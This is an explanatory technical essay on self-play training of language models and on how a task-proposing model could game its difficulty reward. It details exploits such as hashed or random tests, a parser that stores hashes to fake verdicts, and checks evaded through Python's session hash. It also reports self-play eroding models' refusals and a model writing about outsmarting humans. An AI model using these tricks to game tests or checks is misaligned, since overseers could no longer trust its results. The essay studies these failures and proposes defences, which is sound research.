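One reader of *Absolute Zero* suggested that a proposer could also make tasks look hard by writing ones the solver would refuse. Many language models refuse requests that seem harmful, such as writing code to break into a computer. A verifier that checks only for a correct answer would mark a refusal as a failure. If the solver refused six times out of eight and answered correctly twice, the solve rate would be 0.25, the same as for a hard problem that it attempted all eight times and solved twice.

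Training would then reinforce the two attempts in which the solver complied, making it less likely to refuse next time. As the solver refused less, these tasks would earn the proposer less reward, and the proposer would gain by moving on to requests that the solver still refused. The loop could gradually train the solver to stop refusing, even though harm is not part of either role's reward. The damage might also spread beyond these tasks. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

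This is a conjecture, and the available evidence points to a different cause for the loss of refusals in self-play. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained with the *Absolute Zero* method on requests for risky code. The 7-billion-parameter coding model refused 31.3% of these requests before self-play and 0.6% afterwards. The 14-billion-parameter version's refusal rate fell from 32.5% to 5.0%. But when the researchers examined the tasks and solutions from self-play, they found ordinary coding exercises with no explicitly harmful content.

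They also trained the original 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the solver's correct answers. This step involved no proposer and no reward. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of safe responses was 70.5% for the original model, 63.5% after self-play and 52.25% after imitation. So training on harmless coding exercises can weaken a model's refusals even without rewarding a proposer for difficulty.

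A similar decline appears in models that start with high refusal rates. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports on three instruction-tuned models, which developers have already trained to follow requests and decline harmful ones. Their refusal rates fell from 96–99% to 70–75% over 500 steps of self-training with either *Absolute Zero* or another method, EVOL-RL. A proposer would have many more refusals to exploit in these models than in the ones Shao and colleagues tested.

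A falling refusal rate is therefore a reason for concern about the solver, but it is not evidence that the proposer has learned to provoke refusals. A developer could check for that by counting refusals separately from wrong answers on the proposed tasks. If refusals made up a growing share of the failures, it would be much more plausible that the proposer had learned to provoke them.

### What the proposer would have to know

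Wei and colleagues suggest that a proposer unaware of its situation might not find the best strategies, but how much awareness it needs depends on the strategy.

To come up with the hashed test, the proposer would have to know or guess that the solver makes several attempts, that the reward depends on how many pass, and that a checker will run the test more than once. A hashed test that passes a quarter of the time also has no obvious partial version that would appear by accident and earn some reward.

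A plain random test is easier to find by accident, since real software already contains "flaky" tests, which sometimes fail for no good reason, perhaps because they depend on timing. If a flaky test passed the validity checks and earned a high reward, training would make the proposer more likely to choose another. Self-play SWE-RL instructs the proposer to leave out flaky tests.

Tunnel vision can arise even more easily. A proposer that writes multiplication problems will vary their length by chance. If slightly longer problems earn slightly more reward, training will favour them, and the next round can build on that longer length. The same gradual process could lead to tasks that the solver refuses, if the proposer sometimes phrases a request suspiciously.

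The prompts also give proposers some information about their situation. The prompt for removing code in Self-play SWE-RL tells the model that its bugs will become training data for a bug-fixing AI system. It lists the requirements for a valid bug but does not mention the solve rate or the number of attempts. The *Absolute Zero* prompts ask for programs that are hard for a "test subject" to work out, and describe the exercise as an I.Q. test.

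This wording helps explain what Zhao and colleagues call the "uh-oh moment". At step 132 of training, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote that it should design an absurdly convoluted Python function to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues saw several worrying passages from this model and concluded that such systems still need oversight.

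The paper does not label the role in which the model wrote this passage, but it was almost certainly the proposer, because the passage is about designing a function whose output is hard to deduce from its input. The proposer has to do this when it writes an output-prediction task. The prompt had asked for something difficult, and the model exaggerated the request. The model did not mention its reward, the solve rate or any way to exploit them, so the episode is weak evidence that it understood its situation. The episode does suggest that a proposer can come to describe its job as defeating the solver rather than teaching it.

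### What happened in the experiments

The dominant challenger is a theoretical result, and the experiments give little sign that proposers were moving towards it. They barely seem to have responded to the solve rate. When Wei and colleagues gave the proposer only +1 for a valid bug and −1 for an invalid one, the solver ended up almost as good as with the full reward.

They suspect that the solve rate is too noisy for the proposer to learn much from. The formula supports this. For a task at the optimum, the reward from eight attempts has a standard deviation of about 0.25, which is larger than the 0.15 difference in expected reward between that task and one the solver passes half the time. The proposer also can't learn from a single number what made a task hard.

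Training the proposer also made only a modest difference in *Absolute Zero*. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, its overall average on coding and mathematics tests was 45.4, compared with 46.8 when they trained both roles. *CompassPlay* repeated the comparison with a different 7-billion-parameter model. The difficulty reward raised the coding average from 55.0 to 56.9, but the mathematics average fell slightly, from 48.0 to 47.7. The solver-only figures in *CompassPlay* come from a single run, so differences of this size could easily be noise.

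If the proposer learns little from its reward, it will be slow to discover how to exploit that reward, but the reward will also contribute little to the training. A developer who makes the signal more precise, by sampling more attempts or training for longer, may get a proposer that is both more useful and better at exploiting the reward.

Some observations do fit the theory. Zhao and colleagues found that programs became more complex during training, although the reward had no term for complexity. They also found that the proposer's programs scored an average of 0.27 points higher on a standard complexity measure than versions the solver wrote to do the same thing. The gap is small, since the measure adds at least a full point for each loop or branch. The proposer's prompt also asks for complex programs, so the reward may not be the cause.

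In other cases, by contrast, proposers made only trivial additions or changes. In one variant, Zhao and colleagues required some new programs to build on earlier ones, which gave the proposer an easy way to chain tasks. The new programs often just returned the earlier program's output unchanged, which added no difficulty. When Wei and colleagues gave their proposer only a basic instruction to add bugs, it tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Solvers learned more when the prompt told the proposer to remove large pieces of code, and more still when some prompts told it to undo past changes to the software. In that system, the wording of the instructions seems to have mattered more than the solve-rate reward.

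These runs were fairly short, at 150 steps for Self-play SWE-RL and up to 500 for *Absolute Zero*, so they can't show what a proposer would do with much more training. Bailey and colleagues saw their proposer's tasks degenerate during long theorem-proving runs.

### Keeping self-play shallow

Wei and colleagues conclude that developers should not want this kind of self-play to reach its optimum, since the proposer's best strategy teaches the solver nothing. They think a "shallower" proposer can still be useful, because a language model can write varied and challenging tasks before it learns that strategy.

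The first is to base the tasks on large and varied real-world data, such as code repositories or documents. A proposer that starts from a different repository each time has more material than one that starts from its own earlier puzzles, so it is less likely to settle into a single type of task. But real data doesn't remove the incentive, and the proposer could plant a random failure in a real codebase as easily as in an invented one.

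They also advise against letting the proposer move far from the behaviour that its initial instructions produce. Within that limit, it can still learn to pass the validity checks and to judge difficulty somewhat better. A common way to set the limit is a KL penalty, which lowers the training objective as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the one it started as. Zhao and colleagues used no such penalty, so nothing in their objective held the proposer to its starting behaviour. If the limit is tight, the proposer may not adapt as the solver improves. In Self-play SWE-RL, a reward for validity alone worked almost as well, so a developer would lose little by dropping the solve rate from the reward. The proposer still changes during training, because it shares its network with the solver.

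The third recommendation is to keep exposing a model to human language when using self-play to improve its natural language. If two models communicate only with each other, nothing rewards them for keeping to ordinary English, and a private code may be more efficient. Wei and colleagues also mention the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. A player that cares only about money should accept any positive amount, but people often reject offers they consider unfair, so a model that learned the game only from self-play would misjudge human players. Self-play SWE-RL avoids the problem by using the tests that the proposer removed, instead of written bug reports, to show the solver what the software should do.

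## Restricting what the proposer can write: tests, programs and comments

A developer can limit what the proposer writes instead of adjusting the reward. If the system computes the answer key or runs the tests, the proposer can't tamper with them. These limits narrow the range of tasks, and existing systems differ in how much range they give up for this protection.

| What the proposer writes | What the system supplies | Loophole |
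|---|---|---|
| A theorem to prove | A proof checker | Theorems that are false, trivial or needlessly convoluted |
| A formal specification of a program | A program verifier | Specifications that a useless program satisfies |
| A function that checks answers | Python, to run the function | Functions that accept answers for arbitrary reasons |
| A program and an input | Python, to compute the answer | Answers that vary, or that no solver could work out |
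| A bug, a choice of tests, a test script and a parser | The software and its test files | Verdicts that have nothing to do with the repair |

In Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, the proposer needs to write only the statement of a theorem. The solver writes a proof, and the proof checker accepts it only if every step follows, so the proposer can't influence whether the checker accepts a given proof. It can still choose a bad statement. A false statement earns nothing under a difficulty reward, because every attempt fails. Contradictory assumptions are more of a problem, because anything follows from a contradiction and the solver can prove the theorem without dealing with its conclusion. If the contradiction is hard to spot, most attempts will fail and the proposer will earn a high reward.

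In *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022) gave their proposer control over which answers counted as correct, too. It wrote puzzles as short Python functions, and an answer was correct if the function returned True. One puzzle was to find a number c such that c + 50000 equals 174653. This format rules out ambiguity because the function is both the question and the verifier, but it also lets the proposer write a verifier that accepts almost anything.

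Their system therefore discarded puzzles with trivial solutions, along with duplicates and puzzles that Python couldn't parse. If the answer was an integer, for example, the system tried every value from −10 to 100 and dropped the puzzle if any worked. These filters removed about half of the puzzles. The search for trivial answers would also reject a puzzle whose function scrambles the number it receives and accepts a quarter of the results, since the chance that all 111 values fail is less than one in a trillion. A proposer could get around the search by also requiring a number above 100. But Haluptzok and colleagues did not reward their proposer for difficulty, so it had no incentive to do this.

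### Three checks on a program

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues put each proposed program and input through three checks.

First, the program has to run on the input and return something without an error.

The system also rejects programs that use any module on a banned list. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a safety measure, and the list includes modules for starting other programs and reading system settings. It also includes `random`, `time` and `datetime`, the easiest ways to make a program's output change from run to run, and `hashlib` and `bcrypt`, which compute hashes. A solver can't work out a hash by reasoning, so a program that returned one would be hard for the solver but teach it nothing.

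The third check is for determinism. The system runs the program again on the same input and rejects the program if the outputs differ. A proposal that fails any of the three checks counts as badly formatted and earns the proposer a reward of −1.

Two runs are a weak test of determinism. Suppose a program usually returns one value but returns a second value in 10% of runs. It passes if both runs give the usual value or both give the second one, so its chance of passing is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Zhao and colleagues chose two runs to save compute. More runs would help, but only slowly when the second value is rare:

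| How the output varies | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second value in 1% of runs | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Second value in 10% of runs | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Second value in 50% of runs | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.002 | almost 0 |
| Looks random, but depends only on a hash of the input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Output that rarely varies does little harm when the solver has to predict it. Among programs that return a second value 10% of the time and pass the check, only about 1% have that value in the answer key, so a solver that works out the usual value is almost always right. More randomness would make tasks harder, but the check would reject more of them. A program that picks one of four values at random passes two runs a quarter of the time. Even if each accepted task earned 0.65, about the highest average a difficulty reward can give, the −1 for each rejected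 task would bring the proposer's average down to about −0.59, so the check still discourages such programs.

A program that seeds a "random" choice with a hash of its input makes the same choice on every run, so running it repeatedly can't detect the hashing. The ban on `hashlib` doesn't prevent such programs, since a few lines of arithmetic can scramble a number well enough.

The check also passes programs whose output changes only when Python restarts. Zhao and colleagues describe the two runs as independent, but their published code calls the function twice within one Python session. Python's built-in `hash` function, which needs no import, normally returns a different number for the same text each time Python starts, but the same number throughout a session. A program that returned the last digit of this number would pass, even though its answer key would be right only for that session.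 Restarting Python between the two runs would catch such a program nine times out of ten.

### When the program becomes the verifier

The proposer has more influence over the other two types of task in *Absolute Zero*. In one, the solver gets a program and an output and has to find an input that produces that output. Several inputs may work, so the verifier runs the proposer's program on the solver's answer and compares the result with the recorded output. The program does the same job as the checking function in a puzzle.

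This allows a version of the hashed test even when the proposer writes no tests. The proposer can again write a program that scrambles its input and returns the remainder after division by four. If the recorded output is 3, about a quarter of inputs are correct, so a solver that guesses eight different inputs will pass about twice on average.

The program could also change what counts as equal. Python lets programmers define objects with their own comparison rules, and the published check loads the proposer's code before it compares the two results. If the recorded output were such an object, the proposer's rule would determine whether the solver's answer matched. The code allows this, though no one has reported such an exploit, and a developer could prevent it by accepting only ordinary outputs such as numbers, text and lists.

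In the remaining type, the solver writes the program. The proposer takes an existing program and writes a set of inputs and a message about the program, and Python computes the outputs. The solver sees the message and half of the input–output pairs. Its program has to reproduce the hidden half too, so it can't pass by listing the answers it has seen. The message is included because many programs fit any handful of examples, but Zhao and colleagues place no constraints on it, so it can be helpful, empty or false.

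In one of their examples, the program replaces each number in a list using a small table (0 becomes 2, 1 becomes 3 and so on) and adds up the results. The solver has to find the rule, and learns from the message only that the function turns a list of integers into a single integer. The five visible examples happen to contain enough information for a solver that guesses the kind of rule to work out the whole table. If they had contained only zeros and ones, the solver could not have known what happens to a 3 or a 4, yet the task would still have been valid.

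### The five files that define a bug

Self-play SWE-RL gives its proposer much more to write. Wei and colleagues wanted a system that needs only a piece of software and a working installation of it, with no prior knowledge of the programming language, the existing tests or how to run them. The proposer has to find all this out for itself, and then submits five files:

- a patch (a list of changes to the code) that introduces the bug
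- a list of existing test files
- a script that runs those tests
- a parser, which turns the script's output into a list of passed and failed tests
- a second patch that deletes or weakens tests, so that the bug is harder to detect

The solver starts from the software as the two patches leave it. Its instructions contain the second patch in reverse, which shows what the missing tests require. Before the solver sees the task, the system checks the five files:

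| Requirement | What it blocks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The listed test files exist in the original software and include every file that the second patch changes | Tests that the proposer invented | A choice of unreliable or narrow tests |
| The parser produces a list of tests marked passed or failed | Unreadable results | False results in the right format |
| More than a minimum number of tests pass on the original software | Scripts that fail working code | Scripts that recognize the original code |
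| The bug changes a minimum number of files | Bugs confined to too few files | Needless changes in extra files |
| A minimum number of passing tests fail once the bug is in place | Changes with no effect | Failures that come from the script or parser |
| Some of the failing tests pass after the second patch | Patches that do nothing to hide the bug | Other failing tests that still give it away |
| Undoing the changes to any one file makes at least one failing test pass | Files that the proposer changed only to reach the minimum | Needless changes in a file that also contains part of the bug |

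Wei and colleagues call the last check inverse mutation testing. It stops a proposer from meeting the minimum number of files by breaking one file and making harmless edits to several others. But it can also reject good bugs. If every failing test depends on two broken files, repairing only one of them won't make any test pass, so the bug fails the check even though both files matter.

Nothing on the list runs the same code twice, so unreliable tests can get through. A test that fails at random in 10% of runs has a 9% chance of passing on the original software and then failing on the buggy version, which makes it look as though it detects the bug. The solver is rewarded only if every test passes. With 13 such tests, a perfect repair would succeed only about a quarter of the time, which is close to the rate that gives the proposer its highest reward.

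A proposer could deliberately write a parser that passes the system's checks without relying on luck. The system runs these checks on the original software, the buggy version, the buggy version with weakened tests, and versions with one file restored. The proposer wrote both patches, so it can construct all of these versions in advance. It could store a hash of each one in the parser, report the expected results for those versions, and give any other code a verdict based on that code's hash. This extends the trick that Wei and colleagues describe for a test that has to pass on the original code. Adding more checks of the same kind wouldn't prevent the exploit, because the proposer could store the hashes of those versions too.

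A better check would use code that the proposer can't predict. Developers could rewrite the original software in ways that don't affect its behaviour, for example by renaming variables inside functions, and require the tests to pass on several rewritten copies. Legitimate tests would nearly always pass. A hashed verdict that passes 26% of the time would pass on all three of three copies only about 2% of the time. Developers could instead write the script and parser themselves, but they would have to do so for every piece of software, which Wei and colleagues wanted to avoid.

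The system also restricts the solver. It restores the test files before judging a repair, so the solver can't pass by editing them. It deletes the software's version history because the solver could copy the original code from it.

The system can also create tasks without the proposer, by turning the code left by a solver's failed repair into a new task, with the failed repair as part of the bug. Wei and colleagues wanted these "higher-order" bugs because they resemble the mistakes programmers make while working, whereas many of the proposer's bugs consist of missing code. The system repeats this process no further than one step, since more steps would be more likely to repeat existing bugs. However, the new tasks use the old tests. If an unreliable test rejected a correct repair, the solver's new task is to fix code that already works.

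The solver improved despite these gaps. It gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, starting from a 32-billion-parameter coding model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Both tests describe problems in ordinary language, and the solver never saw such descriptions during self-play. It also stayed ahead of a model trained on the same software with human-written problem descriptions and tests, although the standard error on SWE-bench Verified is around 2 points. A training pool full of random verdicts could not have produced these gains, so most of the bugs were probably sound. But the proposer barely responded to the solve rate, so the result doesn't show that the checks would stop a proposer that was trying to get past them.

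### Comments as a side channel

Python ignores comments, so running a program doesn't check whether its comments are true. But the solver reads them, and so does any model that sorts or judges the tasks.

In early versions of *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues noticed that the proposer's comments sometimes explained what a function did. They tried removing all comments, including the descriptions at the top of functions, to make the tasks harder for the solver. Performance dropped significantly, though they give no figure. They suggest that the code was the proposer's only way to communicate with the solver, and that hints in the comments made some otherwise impossible tasks solvable.

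The difficulty reward gives the proposer a reason to leave such hints. A hint that raises the solver's chance of passing from 1% to 20% increases the proposer's expected reward from 0.07 to 0.63. The hint may also help the solver learn, but if the comment contains the answer, the solver may learn only to look for answers in comments.

The drop has another possible explanation. The proposer sometimes used comments to plan a program while writing it, and its prompt contains examples of earlier tasks. If the system removed the comments before storing those tasks, the proposer would have seen only programs without comments. It might then have stopped planning this way, which could have made its programs worse. Zhao and colleagues do not report a test that separates the two explanations. Hiding comments from the solver but leaving them in the proposer's examples would be one way to do so.

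Zhao and colleagues found a similar leak in global variables, which a program defines outside its main function. Some of these variables gave away the correct answer, but removing them also lowered performance, so they were left in. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the solver may still reason its way to an answer it can see, and learn from doing so. They also suggest that removing the variables may have made the reward harder for the proposer to learn from, because it was being rewarded for programs that the system had altered.

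Comments can also mislead the solver, for example by describing a function as sorting a list in ascending order when it sorts in descending order. If the solver trusts the comment in six attempts out of eight, the solve rate is 0.25, and the proposer earns as much for an easy program as for a hard one. The solver might learn to read code instead of trusting comments, which is useful up to a point, but the proposer could reuse the trick for as long as it worked.

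Self-play SWE-RL uses its prompt to discourage hints. It instructs the proposer not to leave comments that reveal the bug or contain the correct code, and to delete tests instead of commenting them out, since the solver could read commented-out tests too. The seven checks don't enforce these instructions. A developer could enforce some of them automatically, for example by searching the comments in the buggy version for lines of the original code.

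In ACES, the puzzle generator that filled its archive with inflated claims, the comments misled the labelling model instead of the solver. Dharna and colleagues report that this happened in an experiment that started with only three puzzles in the archive. The system gave the generator a target combination of skills from ten areas of programming, such as tree traversal or string manipulation. Python checked that each puzzle's solution worked before the labeller read the code.

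The generator's prompt listed the skills, so it was natural for the generator to repeat them in a comment. Checking the solutions didn't catch the wrong labels, because the solutions themselves worked.

Pourcel and colleagues fixed the problem in ACES by showing the labeller only the Python solution, without its description. Removing comments did harm in *Absolute Zero*, but there the reader was a solver, which comments can help. A model that classifies a task doesn't need the proposer's account of it. A developer could therefore store two versions of each task, one with comments for the solver and one without for any model that judges it.

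Even after comments are removed, the proposer can still suggest that a program traverses a tree by naming a function `traverse_tree` or including unused code copied from a tree-traversal program. Automatically renaming identifiers and removing unused code would prevent most of this. Where possible, developers can measure the property directly instead of asking a model about it. To find out whether a solution uses recursion, for example, a developer can run it and check whether any function calls itself.

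### What formal specifications add

A test suite checks a program on a limited number of inputs, so a wrong program can pass. For example, if a prime-checking function is tested only on 3, a function that returns True for 3 and False for everything else will pass. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaced tests with formal specifications, which describe mathematically what a program has to do for every permitted input. It used Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs.

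A specification in Verus consists mainly of preconditions, which state what the program may assume about its input, and postconditions, which state what must be true of its output. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the precondition is that the list isn't empty. The postconditions are that no number in the list is larger than the result, and that the result appears in the list. The proposer writes the specification, and the solver writes the program along with enough of a proof for Verus to confirm that the program meets the specification on every input.

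This closes the loopholes that depend on random or hashed verdicts. A specification of this kind describes the relationship between inputs and outputs, so it can't draw a random number or examine the text of the solver's code. Two programs that return the same output for every input either both satisfy it or both violate it. The proposer also doesn't write a script or parser.

Wilf and colleagues started from 274 problems that came from people and had a 3-billion-parameter model propose more. The resulting solver got 25.3% of a separate set of programming problems right on the first attempt, compared with 11.0% for a solver trained only on the original 274. On another set, the figures were 16.2% and 11.0%. Using the verifier to choose training solutions was important, since the score on the first set fell to 11.3% when the solver trained on all its answers, right or wrong.

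The system checked each proposed specification by attaching it to a dummy program and having Verus assume the program was correct, so that only errors in the specification itself would show up. Of the distinct specifications, 47.7% passed. Without this filter, the system would have used 2.1 times as much compute on attempted solutions. The solver would have ended up the same, because Verus accepts no solution to a specification it can't process, so a malformed task never leads to a reward for a wrong answer.

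A well-formed specification can still be useless. Suppose the proposer specifies a program that finds the largest number in a list but doesn't require the result to appear in the list. A program that always returns 2,147,483,647, the highest value this integer type can hold, then satisfies the specification, because no number in the list can be larger. Verus would correctly accept it. Contradictory preconditions are worse. No input meets them, so every program satisfies the specification.

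The dummy program can't reveal either problem. Wilf and colleagues write that it tests for logical consistency, but if Verus accepts the program without checking it, it doesn't have to prove that a real program could meet the specification or that a useless one would fail. A developer could test for weak specifications by trying a few trivial programs, such as ones that return zero, an empty list or the input unchanged, and rejecting any specification that one of them satisfies. Haluptzok and colleagues similarly tried small integers on their puzzles.

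A difficulty reward would discourage the most obvious cases, because the solver would pass them every time and the proposer would earn nothing. But it would favour a long specification that looks hard and has a gap the solver finds in a quarter of its attempts. Training would then make the solver better at finding gaps in specifications rather than at writing the programs they seem to describe.

The proposer could also exploit Verus's rejection of some correct programs. No general-purpose verifier can accept every correct program and reject every incorrect one, and Verus is designed to reject some correct programs rather than accept incorrect ones. Wilf and colleagues trained their solver only to imitate verified solutions, partly because penalizing failures could punish it for writing correct programs. A proposer rewarded for difficulty could aim for specifications that are easy to satisfy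 but whose solutions are hard to prove correct, and the solve rate would not distinguish these from hard programming problems.

Their experiment can't show how often this would happen, because their proposer earned no reward. It received examples labelled with the solver's current success on them, along with a request for a new problem of a given difficulty. It controlled difficulty only loosely. Solve rates averaged 0.55 for problems requested as easy and 0.36 for those requested as hard, and the two groups overlapped a lot.

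## Rejecting invalid tasks before training: a controlled experiment

*Absolute Zero* lowers the proposer's reward for an invalid program and also keeps the program out of the solver's training pool. Because it always does both, its results can't show which matters more. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu and colleagues separated the two by changing the rewards independently of the gate that decides which tasks enter the training pool. Training stayed stable under every reward they tried when the gate was strict, and on their Python task no reward kept it stable without a strict gate.

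### Seven versions of the same loop

Pu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs and predict their outputs. A gate lets a program into the training pool only if it passes the two-run check from *Absolute Zero*. When the gate is off, invalid programs can enter too.

The solver's reward also comes in two versions. The grounded version rewards answers that match the executor's output. The self-agreement version rewards answers that match the solver's other attempts at the same task, without using the correct answer. The proposer's reward is likewise either grounded or based only on the model's own answers, which gives four combinations. Pu and colleagues ran all four with the gate off and three with it on, including the one in which neither role's reward used the correct answer.

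Python makes the results harder to interpret, because the model saw a lot of it before this training and because some programs have no single clear output. Pu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in a small language of their own, with 15 operators: nine for arithmetic, five for comparisons and one for if-then choices. A typical expression would be ADD(MUL(x, 3), MAX(x, y)), which gives 11 when x is 2 and y is 5. Every expression either returns one integer or fails, for example by dividing by zero. The gate for this task evaluates each expression at 25 pairs of small numbers and rejects it if it fails on any of them.

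| Gate | Solver's reward | Python accuracy | Twin-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |
| On | Grounded or self-agreement | 0.67 to 0.71 | about 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | below 0.01 | about 0.53 |
| Off | Self-agreement | below 0.01 | below 0.53, falling to 0.18 in one run |

The gate almost certainly mattered in the Python runs. The solver became several times more accurate with it and lost nearly all its initial ability without it. All the runs included a small KL penalty, which mildly pulled the solver towards the starting model, but this did not prevent the collapse.

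The twin-task results are less clear. The test had 150 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points. Some of the rise from 0.53 to 0.60 could be chance, but the fall to 0.18 is too large to be explained that way.

### Answers that nobody could work out

The first route to collapse starts with programs whose output the solver can't determine by reading them. Suppose a program puts three words in a Python set and returns them as a list. Python can order the words differently each time it starts, so there are six possible outputs, and the executor records whichever one it gets. A solver that understands the program still has to guess the order. If it guesses each order equally often, it passes one time in six. Under the reward formula in *Absolute Zero*, with eight attempts, such a task earns the proposer 0.60 on average, close to the maximum average of 0.65.

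Side effects cause similar trouble. A program that adds an item to a stored list every time it runs returns a longer list on the second run. Decimals can also cause errors because Python displays 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, so a solver that answers 0.3 fails.

A grounded reward doesn't help with any of these, because the problem is the executor's output. The solver earns reward for lucky guesses, as it would with a random test.

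Results on the twin task support this account. Its expressions never have ambiguous outputs, and the solver with a grounded reward did not collapse when the gate was off. Pu and colleagues conclude that the explicit gate is redundant in that case. That may be true for preventing collapse, but the solver also failed to improve without the gate, so the gate may still have helped it learn.

However, the two-run check misses the decimals and may miss some of the sets. The gated runs still succeeded, so a few such programs are presumably harmless.

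Lucky guesses also don't fully explain how far accuracy fell. Rewards unrelated to the content of an answer should leave the solver's accuracy near its starting value of about 0.14, but it ended below 0.01. Something must have pushed the solver towards wrong answers. It may have learned a stock response that earned rewards on broken programs and then given the same response to working ones. Reading the collapsed solver's answers would be a simple way to check.

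### A solver that agrees with itself

The second route needs no ambiguous programs. If a solver earns reward for giving its own most common answer, training makes that answer more common, and the next round rewards it again. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out the size of this effect. If p is the probability of the most common answer, and training ran to its optimum under a KL penalty of strength β, the new probability would be

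p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each round multiplies the odds of the leading answer by the same factor, whether or not that answer is right. If the odds double each round, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, 73%, 84% and 91% over four rounds. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction.

This reward can still be useful, because correct attempts all give the same answer while mistakes often differ. If 30% of attempts are right and no single wrong answer makes up more than 10% of them, the reward favours the right answer even though most attempts fail. That could explain how a solver that started at about 14% accuracy improved under a self-agreement reward when the gate was on.

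An invalid program has no right answer for the solver's attempts to converge on. A shared habit, such as answering 0 when in doubt, can therefore determine the majority answer, and training then strengthens the habit. The solver may carry it over to valid programs, where answering 0 also earns full reward as long as all the attempts do it. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of collapse in mathematics, where a solver ended up giving nearly the same final answer to every question.

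Pu and colleagues track the problem by measuring the gap between the solver's agreement with itself and its true accuracy. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts answer 0, three give the correct answer of 7, and one says 5. If agreement is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, it is 0.75, accuracy is 0.19, and the gap is 0.56. If the correct answer had been 0, both figures would be 0.75 and the gap zero. A large gap therefore means that the solver is consistently wrong. If it were merely uncertain, its agreement would be low as well as its accuracy.

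### Why a better-informed proposer made things worse

Pu and colleagues found that when the gate was off and the solver had a self-agreement reward, a grounded proposer, whose reward uses the true answers, sped up the collapse compared with an ungrounded one. They call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. The result is surprising because a grounded proposer might seem likely to protect a solver that has no access to the true answers.

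Their explanation is that the grounded proposer concentrates training on clean tasks. The solver's answers scatter on a messy program, so no answer becomes much more common, but they can quickly converge on a single value when the program is clean. The true answers affect only the proposer's reward, so the solver gets no signal about whether that value is correct, and cleaner tasks just bring it to full agreement faster.

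This explanation is hard to reconcile with the gated runs, where the solver trained only on valid programs under the same self-agreement reward and improved. Valid tasks can't be harmful by themselves, so the damage probably depends on also having invalid tasks in the pool.

The difficulty reward may also play a part. If the solver wrongly answers 0 in six of eight attempts and gets the other two right, a grounded proposer earns a high reward because the solve rate is 0.25. A proposer rewarded only on the agreement between attempts would treat the same task as fairly easy. The grounded proposer would then learn to favor tasks where the solver repeats the same mistake across attempts, and the solver's reward would reinforce those mistakes.

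Results on the twin task don't obviously support the paradox. In the run that fell to 0.18, neither role had a grounded reward, though a run can collapse sooner without ending up lower.

### Letting some invalid programs through

Real gates usually block some invalid programs and miss others, so Pu and colleagues also tested leaky gates. These admitted every valid program and admitted each invalid one with probability ε, which they varied from 0 to 1.

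The training signals diverged before accuracy on new questions collapsed. Raising ε from 0 to 0.05 increased the gap between self-agreement and accuracy from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on new Python questions of the same kind fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy on those new questions was still 0.651 at ε = 0.20 but fell to 0.004 at ε = 0.40.

Pu and colleagues also measured a broader average that included easier questions and other types of task. At ε = 0.40, this average was 0.329, slightly above the 0.313 measured before training. It fell below that starting level only when ε reached 0.70.

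A developer who watched only the broader average would therefore have seen a small improvement even though the solver had lost nearly all its ability at the task it was practising. Testing on that task would have revealed the collapse, but not the trouble already visible in training at 5% leakage. Under self-agreement, the solver's reward would be the most misleading signal, because it rises as the solver's answers become more uniform. The gap is a better early warning, and it is easy to measure in this setting because the executor can supply true answers even if the solver's reward doesn't use them.

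The leak rate is not the same as the invalid share of the pool. If a fraction v of the proposer's programs are valid, then before any filtering for difficulty the invalid share of admitted programs is

ε(1 − v) / (v + ε(1 − v))

With ε = 0.05, invalid tasks make up about 1% of the pool when 80% of proposals are valid and 17% when only 20% are. So even if the gate's leak rate stays fixed, the pool gets worse as the proposer writes more invalid tasks. Pu and colleagues suspect a feedback cycle in which leaked tasks change what the proposer writes, which leads to more leaks.

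They also tried relaxing the gate partway through, with no leakage for the first 150 steps and 5% after that. The run matched the strict one until step 400, so the change would have looked safe at that point. By step 450 its accuracy had dropped to 0.420, against 0.674 for the strict run, and at step 500 the figures were 0.481 and 0.686.

This result is hard to reconcile with the main sweep, where a run that leaked 5% from the start reached 0.668. There is no clear reason why leaking later should do more damage. Chance differences between runs are a likelier cause, because the sweep appears to have had only one run at each leak rate, with a single random seed for the leaks. The thresholds are therefore approximate.

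### The same errors without a proposer

Pu and colleagues call the gate the binding constraint on the stability of self-play, and they argue that a self-play loop tolerates less error than training on fixed tasks. Other experiments support part of this comparison by showing that training on fixed tasks can tolerate some error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of Python problems and randomly reversed the test results for some groups of attempts. When they reversed the results for up to 20% of groups, average scores stayed within a point of those from training without errors, though a loss of about 3 or 4 points is within the uncertainty. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied real test suites that accept some wrong programs and found that training did not amplify these mistakes.

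Pu and colleagues use a theory from *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) for comparison. It relies on Youden's index, which here is the chance that a verifier accepts a correct answer minus the chance that it accepts a wrong one. In the theory's model of training on fixed tasks, verifier errors merely slow learning when the index is above zero, but training makes the solver worse when it is below zero.

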